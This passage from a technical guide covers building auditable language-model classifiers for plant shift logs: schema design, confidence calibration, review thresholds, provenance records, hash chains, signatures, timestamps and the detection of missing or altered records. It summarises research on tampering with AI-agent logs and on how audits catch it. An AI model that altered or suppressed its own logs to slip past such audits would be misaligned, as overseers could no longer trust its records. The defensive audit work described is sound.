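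A second test removed that complication. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Both methods gave valid JSON every time, but accuracy was 91.5% when the prompt requested the format and 48.0% when the decoder enforced it. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations. For example, when the request was for a 30-minute meeting, the model produced a valid entry for 180 minutes. A format check in a maintenance system would also accept "inspect again in 180 days" when the correct interval was 30.

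Enforcing the output format affects larger models differently. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) tested 21 models on writing four kinds of business record, such as orders and invoices. With enforcement, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 0% to 75% correct. The much larger Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on its first attempt, though it reached 100% once it could see its errors and try again. Many of the others scored about the same either way. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that take customers' orders. The strongest model got 83.0% of orders right with a prompt alone and 81.3% with a schema, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

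Two papers attribute much of the accuracy loss to the prompt. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by masking. They tested six open models on maths, science and logic questions and found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of these, the effect was already present when the prompt requested the format but nothing enforced it. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and masking lowered it by 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with and without masking, keeping the prompt and expected format the same, and found that masking consistently matched or beat free generation. The most reliable gains came from schemas that also ruled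 out impossible answers, for instance by requiring exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four words.

Ray's calendar result looks like a counterexample, since both methods had to produce the same object. One possible explanation is that the proof holds only if the schema allows the correct answer in the form the model would naturally write. A schema that fixes the spacing or field order can block that form and push the model into a sequence it handles less well. The proof also covers random sampling, whereas many systems always choose the most probable token.

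A plant can find out how enforcement affects its own model by running a few hundred past entries with and without it and comparing validity and accuracy. Masking suits a short list of labels because it rules out impossible answers, which is how it helped most in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Numbers and free text in the same record need a further check against plant data. *When JSON Is Not Enough* recommends running such a check after the schema has been applied and storing the result with the model's output. For the pump entry, software can confirm that P-204 is in the equipment register and that any words the model quotes as evidence appear in the operator's sentence.

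### Names, descriptions and order of fields

A language model generates each field's value from the text before it, including the field's name, so the name can affect the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this on school maths problems by changing only the name of the field for the working, from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. With the longer name, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.27% to 89.08% correct, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.50% to 48.45%. On a harder set of problems, many of the effects were small or inconclusive. Nobody could have predicted from the wording whether accuracy would rise or fall, so a plant that renames a field should treat it as a change to the model's instructions, give the schema a new version number and test again.

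*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) shows that models follow the field descriptions in a schema as well as the prompt, although developers often regard these descriptions as comments for other developers. Ten configurations of GPT and Claude models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the order of claim and reason. The categories had invented names such as "tomil", so the models had to rely on the definitions. Lin then left the correct definitions in the prompt but swapped them between categories in the schema. Accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100% to 73.3% for GPT-5.5, but by only 2.9 points for GPT-4.1.

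The swap was more drastic than anything a plant is likely to do by accident, and 48 messages is a small set. But a milder version could easily happen if an engineer revises the definition of "routine work" in the prompt after the coding manual changes and leaves the old definition in the schema. Lin advises keeping one master copy of the definitions and generating everything else from it.

Field order also matters, because a model can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet. When Lin added a required reasoning field before the label, GPT-4.1's score rose from 77.1% to 97.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 53.8% to 77.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points even with its built-in reasoning switched on. The strongest configurations were already at or near 100%, so Lin couldn't measure a gain for them, and a plant using a current top model may not see one either.

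The alternative is to let the model reason in free text and then put the answer into the schema, either in a second call or after a hidden reasoning stage. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered most of the accuracy their open models had lost, and Ray also recommends this approach. With two calls, the record should contain both outputs, and software should check that the label in the second matches the conclusion of the first.

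A sensible order for a shift-log classifier's output fields is the quoted evidence, the rationale, the label and, if the model writes one, the confidence score. Putting the rationale before the label may improve the label, but it doesn't show that the rationale describes what produced the label. The JSON standard attaches no meaning to the order of fields, and some software rearranges them when saving, so the plant should also keep the model's raw output.

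### Confidence scores and how to check them

Two common ways to get a confidence score from a language model are to have the model write one, as a percentage or in words, and to compute one from the probabilities of the label's tokens. The second requires access to those probabilities, which some suppliers don't provide.

One requirement for a good confidence score is calibration, which means that about 95% of the labels scored 0.95 should be right. Suppose a plant has experts check 200 records with a score of 0.95, and they find that 172 labels, or 86%, are right. The system is then overconfident by 0.95 − 0.86 = 0.09. Chance alone can hardly explain this gap, because with 200 records the true share of right labels probably lies between about 81% and 91%.

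To get one figure for the whole system, the plant groups its checked records by score, finds the gap in each group and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. This average is called the expected calibration error. With 1,000 records it might look like this:

| Score | Records | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 172 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
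| 0.85 | 500 | 410 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| All | 1,000 | 777 | | | 0.048 |

The largest gap is in the top group, where the scores are too high and a plant would be most inclined to accept the records unread. The scores in the bottom group are too low. The total of 0.048 looks respectable but does not show these differences, so an auditor should ask for the rows as well.

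The other job is discrimination, which means giving right labels higher scores than wrong ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and scores every label 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which labels to review. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Cook and Song compared several methods on both measures, and these are averages over nine of their models:

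| Method | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage written before the label | 0.618 | 0.217 |
| Percentage written after the label | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Five-step scale in words, after the label | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Share of 10 repeated runs that agree | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the label is true | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Probability of the label's tokens | 0.764 | 0.223 |

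Confidence in words, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", was the best calibrated of these but poor at separating right labels from wrong ones. Token probabilities separated them much better. For a plant that uses scores to choose which records people should read, token probabilities are the better starting point, because poor calibration is easier to fix than poor separation. One fix is temperature scaling, which adjusts all the scores with a single number fitted on checked records. Cook and Song expect it to help but did not test it. The choice of model also matters. Their best combination, Qwen 3.5 9B with a variant of the token method, had a calibration error of only 0.053.

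These results come from models that answered without reasoning first. If the model writes a rationale before the label, the label's probability depends partly on that rationale, and a rationale strongly in favour of one category may raise the score even if the category is wrong. A plant that puts the rationale first needs to measure calibration with the rationale in place, and again after any change to the model, the instructions or the schema. It also has to check some of the high-scoring records that nobody would normally review, because otherwise it will have data only on the low scores.

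### When to send a record to a person

With calibrated scores, a plant can calculate its review threshold from costs. Suppose a review costs 4 and an uncaught error costs 100, in any unit. If the chance of error is p, skipping the review costs 100 × p on average. Reviewing is cheaper when 100 × p is more than 4, which is when p is more than 0.04, so the plant should review every record with a calibrated confidence below 0.96.

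Using raw scores here can be expensive. If a score of 0.97 is too high by the same 0.09 as in the example, the real chance of error is 0.12. The rule would accept the record without review, saving the review cost of 4 but incurring an expected error cost of 12.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 80%, a review saves 80 × p and the threshold rises to 0.05. Costs also differ between categories. If reviewers catch every error but a missed safety event costs 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.004. To show that a group of records has an error rate below that, a plant would need to check about 750 of them without finding an error. Having a person read every entry that might concern safety is simpler.

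The "undecided" label, which works alongside the threshold, is useful only if the model chooses it when it should. Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this in a test of factual knowledge, which it revised in October 2026. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The lowest rate listed is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 51% figure predates the revision, which removed easy questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the 4%. If two models each failed to answer 300 questions correctly, a rate of 51% would mean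 153 wrong answers and a rate of 4% would mean 12.

A model that answers more questions correctly isn't necessarily better at abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answers a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But neither is among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, while the small LFM3-1.7B ranks third, at 8%. A plant that picks its classifier by accuracy alone could end up with one that rarely abstains.

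These rates may not carry over to shift logs. The test measures factual recall, whereas Cook and Song point out that uncertainty in classification comes mostly from ambiguity in the task. A plant can run its own version by adding some entries that fit no category and some that are too vague to classify, then counting how many come back as "undecided". It should also count how many clear entries come back as "undecided", since a model that abstains too often moves the work back to people.

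### The complete record for P-204

The record below applies these choices to the pump entry. The identifiers, times and version names are invented.

```json
{
  "record_id": "CR-26-004182",
  "schema_version": "2.3",
  "log_entry_id": "SL-26-01187",
  "entry_time": "2026-01-14T05:38:00+01:00",
  "input_text": "P-204 seal weeping, gland tightened, watch next shift",
  "equipment_tag": "P-204",
  "model_output": {
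    "evidence_span": "seal weeping",
    "rationale": "A leaking shaft seal indicates wear.",
    "label": "equipment_degradation",
    "undecided_reason": null
  },
  "confidence": {
    "score": 0.91,
    "method": "label_token_probability",
    "allowed_mass": 0.98,
    "runner_up": "routine_work",
    "calibrated": 0.84,
    "calibration_set": "CAL-2025-12"
  },
  "checks": {
    "schema_valid": true,
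    "tag_in_register": true,
    "span_in_input": true
  },
  "review": {
    "required": true,
    "reason": "calibrated_below_0.96",
    "outcome": "accepted",
    "reviewer": "supervisor_07",
    "review_time": "2026-01-14T07:10:00+01:00"
  },
  "provenance": {
    "model": "supplier-model-2025-10",
    "instructions_version": "14",
    "temperature": 0,
    "software_version": "5.1.2",
    "run_time": "2026-01-14T05:39:12+01:00",
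    "raw_output_id": "RAW-26-004182",
    "record_hash": "sha256:7be1..."
  }
}
```

| Field | Who or what fills it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id`, `schema_version` | Software | Identify the record and the field names, descriptions and label list in force |
| `log_entry_id`, `entry_time`, `input_text` | Software, copied from the log | Tie the record to the operator's entry, word for word |
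| `equipment_tag` | Software, by matching the text against the equipment register | Lets an auditor find every record for one pump |
| `evidence_span` | Model | Words from the entry that the model cites for its label |
| `rationale` | Model | The model's stated reason, written before the label |
| `label` | Model, from nine allowed values | One of the plant's eight categories, or "undecided" |
| `undecided_reason` | Model | "No category fits" or "not enough information"; empty for any other label |
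| `score`, `method` | Software, from token probabilities | The raw confidence score and how the software obtained it |
| `allowed_mass` | Software | Z, the probability on the nine allowed values before masking |
| `runner_up` | Software | The label with the next highest probability |
| `calibrated`, `calibration_set` | Software | The corrected score and the checked records behind the correction |
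| `checks` | Software | Results of the checks on the schema, the tag and the quoted words |
| `required`, `reason` | Software | Whether a person had to look at the record, and why |
| `outcome`, `reviewer`, `review_time` | Reviewer and software | What the supervisor decided, and when |
| `provenance` | Software | Model, instructions, settings, program and time of the run, a pointer to the raw output, and a fingerprint (shortened here) for detecting later changes |

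The model fills in only four of these fields. The calibrated score comes from the table of 1,000 checked records, where labels scored 0.95 were right 86% of the time and those scored 0.85 were right 82% of the time. Linear interpolation between those points converts 0.91 to 0.84. The chance of error is then 0.16, four times the threshold, so the record went to a supervisor. Seeing "routine work" as the runner-up should remind the supervisor to check the coding manual's rule on gland adjustments before accepting the model's label.

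If the operator had written only "P-204 noise?", the label should have been "undecided" and the reason "not enough information". The software would then have required a review regardless of the score, and the supervisor could have asked the operator about the noise before the shift ended.

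## Recording where a classification came from and protecting the record

The provenance block in the P-204 record names the model, the version of the instructions, the temperature, the software and the time of the run. These details may not be enough to explain a shift in the labels. For example, the labels could change if the plant started expanding abbreviations before passing entries to the model, even if the model, the instructions and the temperature stayed the same.

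### What to capture when the model runs

| Item | What to store | Why an auditor may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The exact text or image file, or its hash if the original is safe elsewhere | Shows what arrived before any software cleaned it |
| Preprocessing | Version of the code that crops images, expands abbreviations or removes names | The model sees only the processed input, and a new crop can cut the crack out of a weld photograph |
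| Model | Hash of the weights file, or the supplier's exact version name for a hosted model | Ties test results to the model that ran |
| Prompt | The full text sent, including any examples | A dozen bearing entries about P-204 in the prompt could explain the label |
| Schema | Version of the field names, descriptions and label list | Models treat these as instructions |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit, whether the decoder enforced the schema | Can change the output of an unchanged model |
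| Serving software | Name and version of the program that runs the model, and the type of hardware | Needed for running the model again |
| Retrieved documents | Identifier, version and hash of each passage that software added to the prompt | The coding manual may have changed since |
| Time | Separate times for the log entry, the run and the saving of the record | Exposes a backlog that someone processed later |
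| Human changes | Old value, new value, person, time and reason | Keeps the model's label apart from the supervisor's |

A hash of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) identifies the model exactly, but the plant can calculate one only if it has the weights file. With a hosted model, the plant has to trust that the supplier's version name always refers to the same model. It should at least avoid names such as "latest", which a supplier can reassign to a new model at any time.

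Software should write these items at the time of the decision. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance also requires this, because otherwise someone has to reconstruct the record after the work is finished. Someone who fills in the model version a month later will probably look up the version running that day and enter it.

Corrections should be added as new entries, with the old ones left in place. The name "supervisor_07" beside a correction is weak evidence of who made it, since any program with access to the database could have written it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software. They recommend storing a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action.

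### Describing the P-204 record in W3C PROV

Plants, suppliers and auditors often name these items differently. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the organisation that maintains the web's technical standards, offers a common vocabulary. It has three basic types:

- **Entity:** a thing with some fixed aspects, which may be physical, digital or conceptual.
- **Activity:** something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities.
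- **Agent:** someone or something that bears responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

Because an entity needs "fixed aspects", the shift log is a poor choice, as it changes every hour. The plant should instead use the entry from 05:38, which stays the same. If the operator corrects the entry, the corrected version is a new entity that revises the old one.

| Relation | Meaning | In the pump case |
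|---|---|---|
| `used` | An activity began to use an entity | The run used the 05:38 entry, the model and the schema |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity finished producing an entity | The run produced the output with the label "equipment degradation" |
| `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a role in an activity, possibly following a plan | The classifier software did the run, with version 14 of the instructions as its plan; the supervisor did the review |
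| `actedOnBehalfOf` | An agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The software acted for the maintenance department |
| `wasInformedBy` | An activity used something that another activity produced | The review used the output of the run |
| `wasAttributedTo` | An entity is the work of an agent | The log entry is the operator's |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | An entity came from another by transformation, update or construction | The reviewed record came from the model's output |

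In W3C's notation, the first row begins `used(run-004182, SL-26-01187)`, with the activity before the entity.

The run used the whole entry, including the words "seal weeping", but that doesn't establish that the label "was derived from" those words. The label may have depended only on the tag P-204. W3C warns against inferring derivation from use, giving the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Provenance records can't show which words influenced the output; that takes a test of the model's behaviour.

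PROV also doesn't establish that any of these relations held. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for the standard, PROV captures someone's account of events, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. W3C therefore lets users group statements into a bundle and record who made them. A plant could keep its own account of the run in one bundle and the model supplier's in another, and an auditor who found different model versions in the two would know whom to ask.

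### Hashes, chains, trees, signatures and timestamps

Protecting the record starts with a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns content of any size into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different contents with the same SHA-256 hash, so if someone changes "seal weeping" to "seal failed", the record's hash will no longer match the stored one.

Harmless changes also break the hash match. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that JSON doesn't fix the order of fields or the format of decimals, so they store events in a stricter binary format. A plant that stays with JSON should hash the exact bytes of the saved file and keep that file unchanged.

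A hash stored beside its record gives little protection, because anyone who can edit the record can also calculate a new hash. Chaining makes this harder. If r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means putting one piece of data after another, the hash of each record is:

h(i) = H( h(i−1) ‖ r(i) )

Editing record 500 changes h(500), which then no longer matches the value used to compute h(501). To hide the edit, someone would have to recalculate every later hash, which a person who controls the database can do. They can also cut off the end of the log, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. The verification routine in *PerceptFence* (2026), a system for filtering what AI assistants see on a shared screen, accepts both a shortened log and an empty one.

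A Merkle tree condenses a batch of records into a single hash that the plant can give to someone else. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. If a round starts with an odd number of hashes, the software commonly duplicates the last one. A year's 12,000 records are reduced to 6,000 hashes after the first round and to the root after 14 rounds.

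To prove that the P-204 record is in the tree, the plant gives the auditor the record, its position and the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor hashes the record, joins the result with its neighbour, hashes again and continues to the top. If the final hash equals the root, the record was in the batch. The proof takes at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, while a list of all 12,000 hashes would take 384,000 bytes. Both are small, so the saving in space matters less than the auditor's ability to check one record against a root obtained months earlier without seeing the contents of the others.

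The plant can then digitally sign the root with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder in the database who doesn't have the private key can build a new tree but can't sign its root. The auditor has to get the public key by a separate route. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a logging system that never accepts a public key merely because it arrived with the signature, since a forger would supply a signature and a public key that match.

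Finally, the plant sends the root to an outside timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that this hash existed at a given time. The usual format is RFC 3161, an internet standard. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, notes that the EU's eIDAS regulation gives a presumption of integrity to timestamps from qualified providers.

An outside timestamp would have exposed the engineer who processed the backlog a week late and gave each result the time of its log entry. The chain would still have verified, but if the plant had a root timestamped every midnight, the first root to include those records would have been dated a week later than the times in them. A nightly timestamp can't expose a record created at 23:00 and backdated to 06:00 the same day, but more frequent timestamps narrow that gap.

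Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what the layers add. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and ran the checks:

| Tampering | Chain alone | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and outside copy of the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

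The chain did not detect changes to the final event because there was no later event to check it against. The tree detected those changes because the software had already closed the batch. Only an outside copy of the root revealed a second version of the log, since each version was internally consistent.

The outside copy in this test was on a public blockchain. The estimated cost for 100,000 events in batches of 100 was $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Most plants, however, are in one of two situations for which Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest alternatives to a blockchain. They consider a chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

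### How long a signature lasts

Digital signatures may stop being secure while the plant still needs the records they protect. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) adds that the two companies are withholding their methods and that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Nobody has published which algorithms are weak, but Mozilla understands that they include at least one widely used public-key system, the type of cryptography used for digital signatures. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities'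 keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common signature algorithm, on 15 March 2027.

Someone who learned to forge the plant's signature in 2032 could sign a false root and date it 2026. The plant can guard against this by having its old roots timestamped again with a post-quantum signature while the old signatures are still hard to forge. It should also store the name of the algorithm with each signature, so that it can find the records that need new timestamps.

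### What recent systems record and what it costs

AuditWeave, Nakrani's library, records the whole path from source to sign-off as six types of event. For P-204, the operator's entry would be a source, the expansion of abbreviations a transformation, and the search for a passage in the coding manual a retrieval. The model's output would be an inference, the label a decision, and the supervisor's approval an attestation. Each event links to the ones it depends on, so an auditor can start from the label and retrieve all the events that led to it, in reading order, along with the result of the chain check.

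In Nakrani's tests, recording an event in the chain took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an unprotected list. With 100,000 events, checking the whole chain took 1.21 seconds and tracing the longest possible history took 0.11 seconds. These are the best of repeated runs on one processor core. Even at the slowest rate in the tests, recording a year's 12,000 classifications with six events each would take less than three seconds in total, so computing time is a poor reason to leave the chain out.

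Nakrani's tampering trials didn't cover an attacker who recalculates the entire chain, and Nakrani says AuditWeave's guarantee doesn't extend to that case. Signed approvals and outside timestamps are planned extensions, so for now a plant using AuditWeave would have to add them itself.

Beshane's system, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, addresses the loss of records in a power cut. Operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, so a power cut can erase the record of a label the classifier has already released. Beshane's software returns a signed receipt for each record, with a field showing whether the data had reached the disk. Waiting for the disk raised the median time from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate from about 27,000 to about 240 requests a second. A plant that classifies a few hundred log entries a day can easily wait, but for a fast camera line, the plant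 would have to measure the delay on its own equipment.

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a stricter structure, in which a language model drafts an argument and fixed software rules decide whether it may enter the record. The argument is a graph of claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainties. The software rejects it unless it passes five checks:

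1. Every claim has a link to evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption for a person to approve.
2. All the evidence comes from permitted sources.
3. Every step that the rules require is present.
4. No claims contradict each other without the graph showing the conflict.
5. Every part that the model wrote has a link to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits, using W3C's relations.

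The third check could have helped with P-204. If the plant had encoded its manual's rule on gland adjustments, an argument for "equipment degradation" would have had to include the claim that the leak persisted. The operator's entry contains no evidence that it did, so the supervisor would have received the claim as an assumption. The one-sentence rationale, "A leaking shaft seal indicates wear", did not show that this evidence was missing.

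Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples, not measurements. The checks also confirm only that each claim is linked to evidence, so a link to an irrelevant passage would pass. In *ProvenanceTrace*, Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) try to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. Their software splits an AI system's answers into single claims and looks for evidence for each one. In a financial test with 23,093 claims, it found support for 87.4%. Another language model helped make those judgements, and the researchers hadn't yet calibrated them against human review, so the figure is better evidence that the method runs at scale than that it judges correctly.

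### Records that were false from the start

None of these protections makes an entry true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with an AI coding agent whose controlling software passes messages to and from the model and also writes the log. They made that software leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The software's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

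Careful reading often fails to detect that a log has been altered. The researchers also copied 115 agent logs and altered each copy in one place. The language model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A human panel flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a second, separate log of the messages between the controlling software and the model, then comparing it with the software's log in both directions. In one set of runs, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

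A plant can route every model call through a gateway that its IT department runs and the classifier team can't change. The gateway would store the time and a hash of each request and response. For a hosted model, the supplier may also keep copies of the calls. The gateway's log can show that the model returned "equipment degradation" for an operator's entry, but not that the entry was true. If the operator typed P-204 while standing at P-240, the logs would agree on the wrong pump, and only the plant's own records, such as vibration readings or the mechanic's work order, could reveal the mistake.

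### Records that never existed

Missing entries are a harder problem, because an entry that nobody wrote leaves no gap in a hash chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no check of the operator's own log can solve it. Suppose two plants have identical classification logs, and each says its classifier processed every shift-log entry in March. This is true at the first plant, but at the second the software skipped an entry and left no trace of it. Any check that reads only the classification logs must give both plants the same verdict. "Complete" would be wrong for the second plant and "incomplete" wrong for the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Signing the logs doesn't help, because the signatures would verify at both plants.

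Entries also go missing without any intent to deceive. Dai and colleagues found that the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, were missing tool calls the model had made in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model made several calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

The simplest remedy is for the shift-log system to issue a sequence number when the operator saves an entry, as with SL-26-01187, and for the classification record to include it. If the classifier's software numbered its own records instead, an entry that never reached the software would leave no gap in the sequence. With shift-log numbers, the auditor can look for entries without a classification record and classification records without an entry. Comparing totals isn't enough, because five missing records and five invented ones would cancel out.

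In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) ran simulations that used gaps in a gateway's numbering to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on every action passing through the gateway. The 95% interval contained the true total in 94.4% of trials when records vanished one at a time, but in only 0.2% when one action in twenty bypassed the gateway. It also never contained the true total when records vanished in blocks of twelve.

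When events have no common counter, capture-recapture, a method developed for counting hidden populations, can estimate how many are missing from the records. Suppose that in one month the shift log contains 90 leaks and a maintenance inspection finds 60, with 45 in both. If the two sources are independent, the inspection found about the same share of all leaks as of the logged ones, which is 45 / 90, or half. Its 60 leaks are therefore about half the total, which makes the total about 120. The two lists together contain 105 different leaks, so about 15 are in neither.

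The assumption of independence is easily violated. If operators tell the inspectors about the leaks they log, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. Theodoro tested a related estimate on working agent software whose logging components he repeatedly shut down. The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, but another 23 runs had dropped out because of integrity problems, and with those counted as failures, the result fell short of the standard set in advance. In a simulation where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one source couldn't see, the success rate fell to 18.7% while the intervals barely widened. An auditor could use such an estimate to decide how hard to look for missing leaks, but not as proof that few are missing.

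Sometimes auditors can't make the comparison, for instance because the plant lost an hour of its shift log in a server move. Zhao and colleagues advise them to return "undecidable", name the record that would have settled the question, and report the loss as a separate finding.

### Signers who are not honest

A signature shows that someone with the private key signed, but not that the signer was honest. According to Beshane, a signer with a valid key can still cheat by dropping a record before closing the batch, or by keeping two versions of the log and showing each to a different reader.

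Giving evidence to other people early makes it harder to remove records or change the log unnoticed. If the supervisor's terminal keeps the signed receipt for each classification, the supervisor can later demand the matching record, and the plant can't easily deny that it existed. If an outside party receives the log's root every night, a second version of the log won't match it. The choice of party matters because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an append-only log run by the operator still requires trust in the operator. An outside party can't help with a record that the signer suppressed before anyone received a receipt or a root.

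### Full inputs, secrets and storage

An auditor would like the plant to keep every input in full, but the plant may have good reasons not to. Shift logs name people, photographs can reveal how a product is made, and prompts may contain process limits that a competitor would value. Some suppliers also forbid customers to log a model's reasoning, which is one reason Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder.

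Storing only a hash of the file protects the content but greatly weakens the evidence. The plant can later show that a file is the one the classifier processed, but only if somebody still has the file. Without the file, nobody can check the label or run the model again.

Hashing short or predictable content doesn't keep it secret, as Beshane warns. If a field contains the hash of one of 40 employee numbers, anyone with the staff list can hash all 40 and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing, and storing that value separately, prevents this.

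A better arrangement is to encrypt the full input, store it apart from the log and put only its hash in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises the actions of AI agents, clears the encrypted content once the retention period ends but keeps the log entry and records the deletion in the chain. The chain can still be verified because its hashes never covered the encrypted content itself. An auditor can see that a classification took place and its outcome, but can no longer read the input.

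The choice of keys determines how selectively the plant can disclose or erase records. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the plant derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each record from the batch key. It can then give an auditor the keys to three records out of a thousand without exposing the rest. Erasing a single record is harder, because deleting its key has no effect as long as the plant can derive it again. A plant that expects such requests could instead give each record an independent random key, which would add 32 bytes per record. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that destroying keys may not satisfy data protection law everywhere, partly because the remaining details can still identify someone.

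The record may also need to protect reviewers' identities. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording public input into AI projects, warns that signatures can expose people to coercion and allows pseudonyms. A supervisor who often overrules the classifier might not want managers to be able to count the overrides easily. Using a code such as "supervisor_07", and having someone outside the line of command keep the list of names, gives some protection while still letting an auditor find the person.

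Storage cost comes almost entirely from the inputs. Bindschaedler and colleagues' events take 512 bytes each with all the protections, so 12,000 of them fit in about 6 megabytes. A camera that takes one 5-megabyte photograph every second produces about 158 terabytes a year. If the plant kept only the images that the classifier rejected or marked "undecided", an auditor looking for missed cracks would have nothing to examine. The plant should therefore also keep a random sample of the accepted images, chosen by a rule that it set beforehand. For safety-critical welds, it should keep all the accepted images for as long as the part is in use.

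## Reproducing a past classification

Keeping the full input also lets an auditor rerun the classification. For P-204, the auditor would send the operator's sentence, version 14 of the instructions and schema 2.3 to the same model at temperature 0 and see whether it returns "equipment degradation". If it does, the model can produce the recorded label from this entry, which makes it less likely that someone later changed the label in the database.

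Even if rerunning the model gives the recorded label, the record could have been backdated by a week or the label could be wrong, because the model can give the same label a week later and can repeat its mistakes. A mismatch is also weaker evidence of alteration than it seems, because language models can give different outputs for the same input when nobody has altered anything.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

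A model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

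The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A language model adds up long rows of numbers in every layer, and the order of addition depends on the batch size, which is how many requests the server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If a request is alone, two parts of the processor may share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, one part adds a, b, c and d in turn. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, so the output for P-204 can depend on how busy the supplier's server was at 05:39. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent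 this, because a seed controls only the random choice of tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

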